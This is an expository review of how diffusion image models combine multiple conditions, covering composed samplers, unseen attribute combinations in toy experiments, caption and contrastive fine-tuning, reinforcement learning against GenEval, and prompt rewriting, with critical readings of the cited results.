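If each cube succeeded or failed independently, the two samplers would succeed on all five cubes 18% and 64% of the time, and both do better than that. The earlier CLEVR result was the opposite, even though Du and colleagues describe their ordinary denoising as exactly the approach of Liu and colleagues. Two cubes succeed almost as often as one, so the failures must mostly occur in the same images. The formula alone evidently doesn't determine whether joint success collapses. Other details of the model and its training also matter, but the two experiments don't clearly show which.

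The corrected samplers can take five times as long, and using a network that outputs a log-probability doubles memory use and computation. In a test on simple two-dimensional distributions, ordinary denoising still did not match the corrected samplers when given the same number of network runs. Du and colleagues conclude that the sampler, not the model, is responsible for failed compositions, which is too general because combining red and yellow also failed with better samplers.

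Another correction generates many images in parallel and gives each a weight that changes during denoising. At intervals, the program copies images with high weights and drops those with low ones. In principle this samples the product exactly. Kim, Ahn and Chertkov (2026), in *Selecting Stable Sampling Dynamics for Compositional Diffusion*, ask which version of the denoising step keeps the weights from varying wildly. For two conditions with weights $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, their choice is the ordinary step, and their formula for the log-weight then reduces to a rate proportional to

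$$\left[s(z,c_1) - s(z)\right] \cdot \left[s(z,c_2) - s(z)\right]$$

where $s$ is the score. An image gains weight while the two conditions push it in the same direction and loses weight while they push against each other. If the pushes are always perpendicular, as they are for separate regions, all weights stay equal and no correction is necessary. The guarantees cover the rate at which the weights change, not the quality of the final images. In some of their experiments, on Gaussian mixtures and molecules, other choices worked better.

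### Composition against joint conditioning

Comparing joint conditioning with composition directly requires a model that accepts the conditions both separately and together. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained such models on coloured handwritten digits, with digit and colour as the conditions. When all pairs were equally common in training, joint conditioning gave the right digit in the right colour 99.98% of the time, compared with 98.15% for composition. When all pairs occurred but some were rarer, joint conditioning stayed at 99.98% and composition fell to 86.10%. When some pairs were missing, joint conditioning fell to 33.14% and composition to 7.40%.

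Gaudi and colleagues blame the network for learning dependences between colour and digit that exist only in the training data. But part of the problem probably lies in the formula, which assumes that colour and digit are independent given the noisy picture. Both are visible in a finished picture, but neither is visible in a very noisy one. If most red digits in training were fours, then under heavy noise, learning that the digit is red makes a four more likely. The assumption therefore fails in the early steps even with a perfect network, and the error grows as the training data become more uneven.

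In *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result on pictures of two digits side by side. They held eight pairs out of training and generated 300 images of each. Joint conditioning got 323 of the 2,400 images wrong, while composition got 171 wrong. With flow matching, a relative of diffusion that learns a velocity carrying noise to images, composition reduced the errors from 158 to 99.

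The layout probably explains much of the disagreement. Two digits side by side occupy separate halves of the picture, the best case for composition, while a digit and its colour share the same pixels. (Joint conditioning can sometimes go beyond its training data as well. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained a model on scenes of one to three objects that could place up to seven.)

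In the bifurcation paper, Doan and colleagues argue that the joint and composed estimates differ meaningfully only during a short part of denoising, so the extra network runs are worthwhile only then. Using composition for the first 15% of the diffusion steps raised accuracy by 5.3 points from 87.2%, close to the result of full composition. For flow matching, the best window came slightly later and gained at most 1.1 points, less than half the gain from full composition.

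The paper's explanation of the mechanism doesn't fit its result. It describes the two estimates as nearly identical at the start and very different in the middle, yet the best window for diffusion is the very start. Small differences under heavy noise may have large effects because the layout forms early. The compute saving is also modest with two conditions, since composition needs three network runs per step and joint conditioning with guidance needs two. These results all come from small images of digits.

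### The counterpart for next-word probabilities

Nothing in the derivation requires images. Let $h$ be the text so far and $v$ a candidate for the next word. For a text predictor, the product formula becomes

$$P(v \mid h, c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto P(v \mid h) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[\frac{P(v \mid h, c_i)}{P(v \mid h)}\right]^{w_i}$$

With an author, a date and a quality level as conditions, the model would run four times per word, once with each tag alone and once with none. The program would multiply the ratios for each candidate word and divide by the sum of these products over the vocabulary. That sum is easy to compute because the vocabulary is finite, so choosing a single word needs no Langevin steps.

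Suppose the text is about a ship's means of propulsion, the author writes about sailing ships, and the date is 1960. With invented probabilities and all weights at 1, the formula gives:

| Next word | No condition | Author only | Date only | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sail | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| steam | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| diesel | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

"Steam" gets the highest probability in the product although neither condition favours it, just as the Gaussian example gave 2. The right answer might well be "sail", if the author was writing historical novels in 1960. A model that received both tags could learn that from the author's later books. The product can't reflect this, because neither run includes both the author and the date.

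The independence assumption is also least accurate where the tags matter most. It requires the author and the date to be independent given the text so far and the next word. At the start of a document, the text gives almost no information about either, so the two remain dependent. For example, an author who died in 1870 would not have published new work in 1960. Pages later, the text may make both the author and the period obvious, but by then the tags add little. In this respect, the opening words of a document are like a very noisy image.

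Normalising word by word also causes an error similar to the sampling error. Before normalisation, the products in the table add up to 0.43. A low total is a sign that the conditions disagree at this point, and dividing by the total discards this information. The program could then continue a text in which every next word is a poor compromise, although an earlier choice would have suited both conditions. If the independence assumption held at every word, the total would always be 1 and the problem would not arise. One remedy is to write several drafts at once, multiply each draft's weight by its total at every word, and drop the drafts with low weights. Image samplers that use weights do essentially the same thing.

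The weights $w_i$ are too coarse here as well. *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), which covers diffusion models for symbols instead of pixels, notes that the combined models are rarely equally reliable and that existing methods give each one a single weight. In text, a date tag might give reliable probabilities for words about technology but poor ones for a character's name, and a single weight can't correct for both. Rare words are a particular risk because the formula divides by $P(v \mid h)$, so a small error in a tiny probability can make the ratio enormous.

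## Unseen combinations and the training data

In the experiments with coloured digits, joint conditioning failed two-thirds of the time when some pairs of digit and colour were missing from the training data, even though every digit and every colour still appeared in it. Generating a missing pair requires recombination, which means joining values that each occur in training but never together. Generating a colour that appears in no training picture would require extrapolation. A model's training support is the set of values and combinations that occur often enough in training for the model to learn them.

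Nobody can list which combinations occur in the billions of captioned images used to train a system like Stable Diffusion, so researchers study unseen combinations by training small models on images they generate themselves. The condition is usually a tuple, a short list of values such as (circle, blue, small), so errors can't come from a text encoder misrepresenting a sentence. All the values describe the same object.

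### The order in which combinations appear

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on 5,000 tiny pictures, each showing one shape on a blank background. The shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight combinations. The training pictures covered four of them: the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one value (the large red triangle, the large blue circle and the small red circle).

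The concept distance between two combinations is the number of values in which they differ:

$$d(C, C') = \sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[c_i \neq c'_i]$$

A small blue circle is at distance 1 from the training data, because it differs from the large blue circle only in size. A small blue triangle is at distance 2, because the nearest trained combinations differ from it in two values. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), Okawa and colleagues generated 50 pictures of each combination and used classifiers to check their shape, colour and size.

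The model learned the trained combinations first, then those at distance 1, and the small blue triangle last. By the 4th epoch it drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but until about the 10th it drew nearly everything in red. Blue appeared at distance 1 around the 20th epoch and at distance 2 around the 40th, quite suddenly. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth attribute, the model learned combinations at distance 3 even later.

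The score rises suddenly partly because a picture counts as correct only if all three values are right, so the score stays low while the model still gets one wrong. A score that gave credit for each value separately rose smoothly over the same period.

Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a simple model. Suppose a combination requires $n$ separate abilities, such as changing the colour or changing the size, and training has a probability $p$ of producing each missing ability in any one time step. After $t$ steps, the probability that all of them are in place is

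$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n$$

Suppose a model has probability $p = 0.1$ of learning each ability it lacks in each epoch, independently of the others. After 10 epochs, it has learned a given ability with probability 65%, but all of a given three with probability only 28%. After 30 epochs, these probabilities are 96% and 88%. Reaching 90% takes 22 epochs for one ability, 32 for three and 44 for ten, so ten abilities take only twice as much training as one. "Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively" (Okawa et al., 2023) calls this multiplicative emergence and suggests that it partly explains why large models sometimes acquire a skill abruptly.

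The formula is the independence baseline applied to learning. If it were right, combining conditions would only delay success, since $P$ approaches 1 for any $n$ as training continues. But it assumes that the model acquires the abilities independently and never loses one. It also gives them all the same $p$, while in the experiment colour lagged behind shape and size. When the model learns one ability much more slowly than the rest, the joint score follows that ability and the multiplication matters little. The evidence for the formula is that its curves look like the measured ones, which is weak support for a general rule about combinations.

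Okawa and colleagues found mostly the same order when they trained on 15,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the attributes. However, one unseen combination appeared before the trained ones, and they put this down to the larger number of women in the data.

### How many examples, and of what

Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of training pictures of one combination from 0 to 300. About 10 pictures of a large blue circle were enough for the model to begin changing colours. Changing shapes took longer, and the model could do it only after the number of large red triangles passed a threshold. In both cases, the unseen combinations needed more examples than the trained ones.

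They conclude that developers who want to keep a model from producing something harmful may not need to remove every example from the training data, as long as the number left is below the threshold. But the threshold was about ten pictures for colour and different for shape, and nobody knows in advance what it is for a given concept in a web-sized dataset.

The choice of combinations in the training data matters as much as the number of examples. In another experiment, every small shape in the training data was a blue triangle, while the large shapes included red circles, red triangles and blue circles. When Okawa and colleagues asked the model for a small red or blue circle, it drew a small triangle. This was consistent with the training data, in which "small" and "small triangle" described the same pictures.

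Fine-tuning did not repair the error. The researchers added one of the missing combinations, such as a large blue triangle or a small blue circle, and continued training at the original learning rate. With the large blue triangle added, the model still drew triangles when asked for small circles. With either of the small circles added, it forgot shapes and colours it had previously drawn correctly. The failure is not inevitable, though, because in four further versions of the experiment, with the roles of the values exchanged, two models got every combination right, while the other two drew the same wrong triangles.

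### Strong conditions and weak ones

If the four training combinations in the first experiment were equally common, then blue, small and triangle were equally rare, since each occurred in one of the four. Rarity therefore can't explain why colour came last. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, offer an explanation based on how much each condition changes the picture. If $G$ is the procedure that draws a picture from the values $z$, the concept signal of the value $z_i$ is

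$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

The training loss measures the error in the network's noise estimate at each pixel. The network therefore reduces the loss more by using a condition that changes many pixels, or changes them a lot.

Park and colleagues trained a model on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and tested it on small blue circles. They could weaken the colour signal by shifting the red and blue closer to the same purple, and the size signal by making the large and small circles closer in size. The stronger an attribute's signal, the sooner the model learned to control that attribute.

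The signals also determined what the model drew before it could draw a small blue circle. Early pictures showed small red circles when size had the stronger signal and large blue ones when colour did. In what Park and colleagues call concept memorization, the output for an unseen combination resembles a trained combination that matches it only on the condition with the strongest signal. As training went on, the output turned sharply away from the memorized combination and towards the correct one. This took longer when the signals were more unequal.

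During the memorization phase, the model fails to satisfy combined conditions even when they apply to one item, with nothing to bind. It can draw blue circles and small circles, so the independence baseline for a small blue circle would be high. But the joint rate is near zero because the stronger condition overrides the weaker one. If training stops during this phase, the failure is permanent.

Park and colleagues also simulate the learning curves with an equation in which the model first moves toward the wrong combination and then switches toward the right one. The simulated curves look like the real ones, but the time of the switch is an input to the equation, so the simulation doesn't explain what causes the switch.

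### Abilities that the prompt does not reach

Park and colleagues argue that the model can already draw the small blue circle at the point in training where the output turns, but the ordinary condition does not yet make it do so. They tested this on checkpoints saved during five training runs. With the ordinary condition, some runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, and the others never did. They then tried two other ways to get the model to draw them.

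- Overprompting asks for a more extreme value than any in the training data. The blue in training was a dull one, with red, green and blue amounts of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), and the overprompted requests went as far as (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).
- A latent intervention changes the vector $h$ into which the network converts the condition. It adds a "blue" direction and subtracts a "large" one, $h' = h + \alpha h_{\text{blue}} - \beta h_{\text{large}}$, which is much the same arithmetic as Magnet's correction to CLIP's vectors.

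In all five runs, both methods began to work at about 6,000 steps. Before then, neither worked, however strongly the researchers applied it. Classifier-free guidance also helped only after that point, which fits its role of amplifying whatever effect the condition already has.

For each checkpoint, Park and colleagues tried several strengths of overprompting and reported the best result, while they tried the ordinary condition only once. This could slightly exaggerate how well overprompting works, but it doesn't explain why every strength failed before 6,000 steps and at least one succeeded in every run soon afterwards.

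The delay between 6,000 and 8,000 steps seems to come from the part of the network that processes the condition. When Park and colleagues put that part of a fully trained model into earlier checkpoints, the checkpoints could draw small blue circles from about the step when overprompting began to work. This happened in only some runs, so it explains only part of the delay.

The results on photographs were more troubling. The researchers trained a model on CelebA portraits of men with hats, men without hats and women without hats, then asked it for women with hats. After two million training steps, the model still drew women without hats when given an ordinary prompt. With latent interventions, it began to draw women with hats after about 500,000 steps. The formula for multiplicative emergence predicts that an ordinary prompt will eventually work, but it did not in that time. In a similar test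 with smiling women, the output moved towards the right combination but never fully reached it, and as it improved on one attribute, it got worse on the other.

Park and colleagues also report a small demonstration in which overprompting improved combinations in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attend-and-Excite and its successors provide stronger evidence that large models have abilities that their prompts don't elicit.

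### Conditions missing from the labels

In the experiments so far, every training picture came with a full and correct set of values. Captions on the web leave things out, usually what everyone takes for granted. For example, people who photograph strawberries rarely write that they are red. Park and colleagues show that an image model of the time drew a red strawberry for the prompt "yellow strawberry", and they designed a small experiment to test whether missing labels could cause this.

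In one experiment, a model was trained on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and tested on blue triangles. The researchers varied the share of red triangles labelled only "triangle", with no colour. The larger this share, the longer the model took to learn to draw a blue triangle. The model had come to treat "triangle" as meaning "red triangle", so as the share rose, the triangle it drew when asked for a blue one changed from blue to purple and finally to red.

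A simple loss function reproduces the drift. Let $z_1$ be how blue the output is, $z_2$ how triangular, and $\alpha$ the percentage of deleted labels:

$$L = \left((1 - s\alpha) - z_1\right)^2 + (1 - z_2)^2$$

With $s = 0.01$, the value Park and colleagues use, the minimum lies at $z_1 = 1 - \alpha/100$. The triangle is fully blue with no deletions, halfway between red and blue with 50% deleted, and red with 100% deleted. Its shape doesn't change.

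The model could still separate colour from shape to some extent. With half of the labels deleted, overprompting produced blue triangles every time after about 1,000 steps, while the ordinary condition still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. In principle, developers can avoid much of the problem by writing fuller captions.

*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) also links successful recombination to having complete information about each attribute during training. It tested recombination on CelebA, training models on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. The second factor it identified is whether a model trains on continuous quantities, as diffusion models do, or has to choose from a fixed set of symbols. MaskGIT, an image model that fills in missing symbols, recombined attributes less well than a diffusion transformer,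 and adding a continuous objective to MaskGIT's training closed part of the gap. Text predictors also choose from a fixed set of symbols, so successes in diffusion models may overstate how well a text predictor can handle unseen combinations. The study's own evidence on language models is preliminary.

### More values and more objects

Two shapes, two colours and two sizes give only eight combinations. Half of them occurred in the training data, and every unseen one was at most two changes away from a seen one. Later experiments use more values and vary how many combinations the model sees.

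In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) drew scenes with a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours. They arranged the 100 possible colour pairs in a ten-by-ten grid and removed whole diagonals, so that every colour still occurred on each object. Removing one diagonal leaves 90 pairs, and removing eight leaves 20. They drew more pictures of the remaining pairs to keep the number of training pictures about the same. They built similar grids for colour and count ("three red spheres") and for colour and relative position.

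In all three grids, performance on the unseen pairs got worse as the researchers removed more diagonals, a decline they describe as a collapse. Colours on two objects were easiest to recombine, counts were harder, and positions were hardest. The same decline appeared in more realistic pictures with varied objects that partly hid one another. With enough training pictures, the models learned individual colours, counts and positions even when some were much rarer than others. With few pictures, crowded scenes hindered learning more than rare values did.

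Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* They separated coverage, the share of all combinations that occur in training, from density, the number of pictures of each combination. Models trained with high coverage and low density did better than models trained with the reverse. Collecting a few pictures of new pairs therefore helps more with pairs still missing from training than collecting more pictures of the same pairs.

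They also tested extrapolation, which the two-value experiments could not do. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures for unseen values inside and outside the training range. The models got 100% on the values they had trained on.

| Condition | Training range | Unseen, inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of a circle | 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8 | 51.5 |
| Position | central square, 36 pixels wide | 97.4 | 29.7 |
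| Rotation of an arrow | 45° to 315° | 100 | 68.0 |
| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | (none) | 52.5 |

Every model drew circles correctly up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed from 27 onwards, a sharp cutoff that the averages on the right do not show. Rotation has the highest average, perhaps because angles wrap around and no untrained angle is more than 45° from a trained one. Even so, only four of the ten models trained on rotation handled every angle, while three made moderate errors and three went badly wrong near 0°. Training on eight times as many pictures did not help with any of the four conditions.

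How the network encodes numbers also matters. By default it used a single linear layer, in which 25 is more than 20. When Sethi and colleagues replaced that layer with either of two standard encodings for positions in a sequence, accuracy on radii outside the range fell from 51.5% to below 10%.

When Sethi and colleagues gave a model two to four conditions and moved one of them outside its training range, the others mostly kept their accuracy. Position was the exception, since an unfamiliar position could also lower accuracy on size, rotation and shape. Most of these failures therefore affect only the unfamiliar condition, unlike concept memorization, where the model omits a familiar value because the combination is new.

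In scenes of several simple objects, Bradley found that the models able to place more objects than any training picture contained had learned local scores, meaning that the estimate for one part of the picture depended only on the nearby pixels and on the conditions for that part. Models that failed had not learned local scores, but when Bradley forced a failing model to use them, it could place the extra objects too. This is good evidence that locality causes the success, at least in scenes where conditions apply to separate places. This kind of locality would not directly help with an author tag and a date tag, because each affects the whole text.

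All these experiments have limits, and most of the researchers state them. Okawa and colleagues compare their small models to laboratory mice, which are useful for forming hypotheses but no substitute for trials on people. Jeong and colleagues object that earlier studies used single objects and continuous inputs, such as amounts of red, green and blue, which allow a very large number of combinations. Park and colleagues add that real concepts are often relational or arranged in hierarchies. Photograph collections also have strong regularities that a request may have to overcome, whereas in a drawing program a blue triangle is as natural as a red one.

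### Pandas, cats and mice

Okawa and colleagues open with pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The model could draw lizards and goldfish in new colours, but when the prompt gave a panda a new colour, the panda usually stayed black and white and the background or lighting took on the colour instead. The researchers suggest that the model had never seen pandas in different colours, while lizards come in many. That is plausible, but there are only a handful of pictures, and nobody checked the training data.

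The panda only partly fits the toy results. Like "small" and "triangle" in the confounded experiment, "panda" and "black and white" always occur together, so the model can learn little from the training data about separating them. Captions also rarely mention a panda's colour, as with the strawberry. Concept memorization, however, would predict an ordinary panda with the new colour missing. Instead, the new colour appeared elsewhere in the image, even though there was no second animal to confuse the panda with. The toy pictures could not have shown this error, because in most of them the background was blank or its colour was fixed by a separate condition.

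Image models also favour familiar arrangements when they depict actions. Asked for a mouse chasing a cat, they tend to draw the cat chasing the mouse, a failure known as role collapse. The training data covers cats, mice and chasing well, often together, but the cat is nearly always the one chasing. Methods designed to improve composition fail in the same way.

*Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) measured the effect with a less absurd pair of prompts. DALL-E 3 drew "a dog chasing a cat" correctly in 21 of 30 images but was much less accurate on "a cat chasing a dog". In the failed images, the animals either did not interact or had swapped roles.

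The same study fine-tuned SDXL on a set with equal numbers of mice chasing cats and cats chasing mice. For "a mouse chasing a cat", images with a missing animal fell from 12 to 4, but images with the roles reversed rose from 2 to 6. For "a cat chasing a mouse", no image had reversed roles before or after fine-tuning. Most likely, fine-tuning taught the model to draw both animals, but it still tended to draw the cat chasing the mouse. The counts are small, so the rise from 2 to 6 is only suggestive, but the difference between the two directions after balanced training is what we would expect from role collapse.

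*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) took 113 rare pairs of concepts and had a language model write a common counterpart for each. Another model then judged whether the generated images contained the required concepts in the right relationship. Newer image models did well on the common pairs but still did consistently worse on the rare ones. Frequency may not explain the whole gap, because the rare relationships may also be harder to draw and the automatic judge may be less reliable on odd scenes. The comparison also can't separate pairs that are uncommon in the training data from pairs that never occur there.

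## Fixes made in training and by rewriting prompts

The cat-and-mouse experiment changed which pictures a model trained on. Developers can also change the training captions, the training signal, or the prompt before it reaches the trained model. Each change targets a different possible cause of binding errors, so how much it helps is some evidence about that cause.

### Longer captions

Web captions leave out most of what a picture shows. In the toy experiment by Park and colleagues, removing the colour from the labels of red triangles was enough to make the model produce red triangles when asked for blue ones. OpenAI addressed the same problem at full scale in DALL-E 3 (2023). It trained a separate model to write long descriptions of the training pictures and used these for about 95% of the captions. Because the image model was then trained mostly on long captions, OpenAI also had a language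 model expand users' short requests before passing them to the image model.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists GenEval scores for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. The success rate for two objects in two colours rose from 19% to 45%, and for relative position from 10% to 43%. Counting stayed about the same, at 49% and 47%.

Not all of this improvement can be credited to the captions. DALL-E 3 also uses T5 as its text encoder, and OpenAI reports in its paper that it made other improvements that it did not test separately. In a made-up example, a model gets 20% of prompts right, 25% after training on long captions, 20% with rewritten prompts alone, and 45% with both. If the developer adds the captions first, they appear to add 5 points and the rewriting 20. In the other order, the rewriting appears to add nothing and the captions 25. Most of the gain requires both changes, so there is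 no correct way to divide it between them, and a developer who measures only the first and last models won't notice the problem.

The technical paper on Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) reports a cleaner test. Its developers trained the same network once on the original captions and once on an even mix of original and machine-written ones. With the mix, the model's success rate at generating two objects in the right colours roughly doubled on GenEval, but it still failed about three times in four. Thin training captions are therefore one cause of binding errors, though clearly not the only one.

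Recent models are commonly trained on long captions. To match that style, Kamath and colleagues asked for prompts of up to 110 words, where the originals had perhaps ten.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

*Progressive Compositionality in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConPair, a dataset of about 15,000 pairs of nearly identical images in which only one image in each pair fits the caption. The other image shows the model what a wrong picture looks like, which even a detailed caption doesn't do.

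GPT-4 wrote the captions and made a false version of each by changing a detail or swapping objects or attributes. Stable Diffusion 3 then generated 10 to 20 candidate images for each true caption. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, checked the candidates against a list of questions about the caption, and the program kept the best one. If every candidate did badly, LLaVA rewrote the caption to fit the image. For each false caption, the program generated 20 images and kept the one most similar to the true caption's image. If the false caption changed a colour or texture, an editing model altered the true caption's image instead, for instance by turning a motorcycle red.

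Some of the pairs are flawed. One published example changes "a blue backpack and a yellow purse" into "a yellow purse and a blue backpack", which describes the same scene. Three annotators checked pairs at random and removed 647 bad ones, but others may remain.

Han and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on this data with an extra loss:

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau) + \exp(s^-/\tau)}$$

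Here $s^+$ is the similarity between the caption's CLIP vector and the image network's internal features for the right picture, and $s^-$ is the same for the wrong picture. CLIP's own loss has the same form and uses $\tau$ in the same way, but with random competitors. Here the only competitor is a nearly identical picture, and both pictures contain a motorcycle, so the word "motorcycle" doesn't help distinguish them. The training went in three stages, from single objects to pairs to crowded scenes.

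Han and colleagues added these changes one at a time and scored each version on T2I-CompBench, the predecessor of T2I-CompBench++. The scores are graded, out of 100:

| Version | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 49.2 | 13.4 | 33.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on ConPair | 63.6 | 47.6 | 61.6 | 17.8 | 35.0 |
| With the contrastive loss | 69.5 | 54.4 | 67.7 | 20.2 | 38.1 |
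| With the three stages | 71.0 | 54.6 | 72.3 | 21.8 | 42.5 |

For colour, ordinary fine-tuning gave 13 of the 20 points, so most of the gain came without the contrastive loss. For shape, the contrastive loss added more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Applying the two in another order might have split the gains differently. The fine-tuning pictures also came from Stable Diffusion 3, a much better model, so Stable Diffusion 2 may have learned from the quality of the pictures as well as from the checked captions.

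Attend-and-Excite, which involves no training, scored 64.0 for colour on the same base model. The base model may therefore already have been capable of much of what the fine-tuning achieved on colour.

### Training against a reward

Diffusion models do not by themselves optimise for prompt alignment, as Gupta (2025) notes in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*. The denoising loss averages errors over the whole picture and adds no extra penalty when an error makes the picture contradict the prompt. Reinforcement learning can reward prompt alignment. The model generates pictures, a program scores them, and training makes pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely.

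Liu, Liu and colleagues did this to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with GenEval's automatic judge as the scorer. The model uses flow matching, and its usual sampler always turns the same starting noise into the same picture. Reinforcement learning needs variety, so they add some random noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images unchanged. For each prompt, the model draws a group of images with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and each image gets an advantage:

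$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training then raises the probability of the denoising steps that led to images with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, keeps the model close to its original version.

The reward gives partial credit. For a count it is one minus the relative error, so three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75. For colours, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colours. The training prompts came from GenEval's own templates, without the test prompts or versions of them with the objects in a different order. In a second experiment, the model trained on 60 kinds of object and faced 20 others in the test. Here are the percentages of correct images before and after:

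| Task | Main test, before | Main test, after | New objects, before | New objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coloured object | 81 | 92 | 87 | 97 |
| Two coloured objects | 52 | 86 | 47 | 77 |
| Baseline for two | 66 | 85 | 76 | 94 |
| Position | 24 | 99 | 26 | 84 |
| Counting | 50 | 95 | 53 | 86 |

The baseline is the square of the first row, as in the earlier TexTailor calculation. Before training, the model did worse than the baseline on two coloured objects. After training, the gap disappeared in the main test, but with new objects the model scored 77% against an expected 94%. It evidently learned something general about binding, but it binds colours better to the kinds of object it was trained on.

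The trained model's overall GenEval score of 95% is questionable. GenEval's judge rejects many correct images from recent models, so a model that scores 95% has probably also learned to draw objects in ways its detector recognises. On T2I-CompBench++, which has different prompts, the colour score rose only from 0.80 to 0.84 and texture slipped from 0.73 to 0.72. The score for two-dimensional position rose much more, from 0.29 to 0.54.

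Overfitting to the reward can also damage the images without lowering the reward. When Liu, Liu and colleagues left out the KL penalty, the GenEval score was still 95%, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, it fell only to 4.01, and they conclude that very little reward hacking occurred.

*GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports less reassuring results. After the same kind of training had brought a model to 94% on GenEval, its average on three other quality scores was 0.84 of the original model's. With the paper's own variant of the training, the figure was 0.89. Training on one skill can also weaken another. A model trained to render text scored 52% on GenEval, while the study's two base models scored 63% and 66% without such training. Developers don't always use the KL penalty as a safeguard, either. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning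 with Flow Matching* (2025) omits it from most of its experiments because the penalty slows training.

Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, trace part of the damage to another standard safeguard, which limits how much the probability of each sampled step may change in one update. A single sample is a noisy guide to how far the whole model has moved. Each step of the sampler follows a normal distribution, so the exact divergence costs almost nothing to compute:

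$$D_{KL} = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{new}}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

$\mu$ is the mean of the step and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Their method blocks an update only if this divergence is already too large and the update would increase it. They report accuracy similar to that of the earlier methods and less loss of image quality for FLUX.1-dev, and they show example pictures for GenEval 2 prompts. If developers start training on GenEval 2 as they did on GenEval, its scores will become harder to trust too.

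The gains suggest that the model had lacked an incentive to bind attributes correctly, because neither the text encoder nor the architecture changed. But the training also gave the model practice on thousands of short, template-like prompts, so some of the improvement may come from handling short prompts better. A language model can achieve that by rewriting the prompts, with no training.

### Rewriting the prompt

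Kamath and colleagues showed GPT-4o three worked examples and asked it to expand each GenEval 2 prompt. In one example, "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave" becomes a paragraph that puts the bus on the left and the microwave on the right. Each gets its own sentences about its surface and details, and the two must not overlap. The image model draws from the paragraph, and the human raters compare the picture with the original prompt. These are their percentages:

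| Model | Elements right, original | Elements right, rewritten | Whole prompt right, original | Whole prompt right, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 64.5 | 69.3 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8 | 69.7 | 14.3 | 19.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 67.0 | 80.4 | 15.3 | 29.5 |
| Bagel | 71.7 | 76.8 | 16.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 85.3 | 26.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 84.4 | 31.0 | 32.3 |

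Each whole-prompt figure comes from about 400 images, so Gemini's gain is five images, which could easily be chance, and Flux's is 57. Flux's weights did not change, and the paragraph-length prompt adds no essential requirements to the short one, so Flux could already draw many of the scenes it had failed to draw from short prompts. The most likely cause of those failures is that short prompts don't resemble the captions Flux was trained on.

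Rewriting prompts seems to make each element more reliable without changing how elements combine. Flux gets 80.4% of elements right with rewritten prompts, which gives an independence baseline of 27%, close to the measured 29.5%. Qwen-Image's score with rewritten prompts is also close to its baseline, calculated earlier. On the shorter prompts of the original GenEval, rewriting raised Flux's score from 73.1% to 95.3%. On GenEval 2, even the best result with rewriting is about one prompt in three fully correct.

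Besides making a prompt resemble a training caption, rewriting puts the objects in separate sentences, which makes it clearer which colour belongs to which object, and it specifies the layout. The left-and-right preface that Yamaki and colleagues tested did both of these in a few words and improved colour binding. Testing a rewrite that added only style and texture would help to show whether the gains come from these changes or from the resemblance to training captions. So would testing rewritten prompts on a model trained on short captions, which should gain little if the resemblance is what matters. Kamath and colleagues did not try rewritten prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1 or SDXL, because the models' developers had not trained them with such prompts.

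The figures for Flux and the Stable Diffusion 3 models may be slightly low because their CLIP encoders cut off the ends of long prompts. According to Kamath and colleagues, the missing text is mostly about style.

### Planning before drawing

Some newer systems, such as ByteDance's open model Bagel, can plan an image by reasoning in text before drawing it. Kamath and colleagues tested Bagel with this reasoning switched on, and having GPT-4o rewrite the prompts still raised its score from 16.0% to 22.3%. These figures don't include a run with the reasoning switched off, so they don't show how much it contributed.

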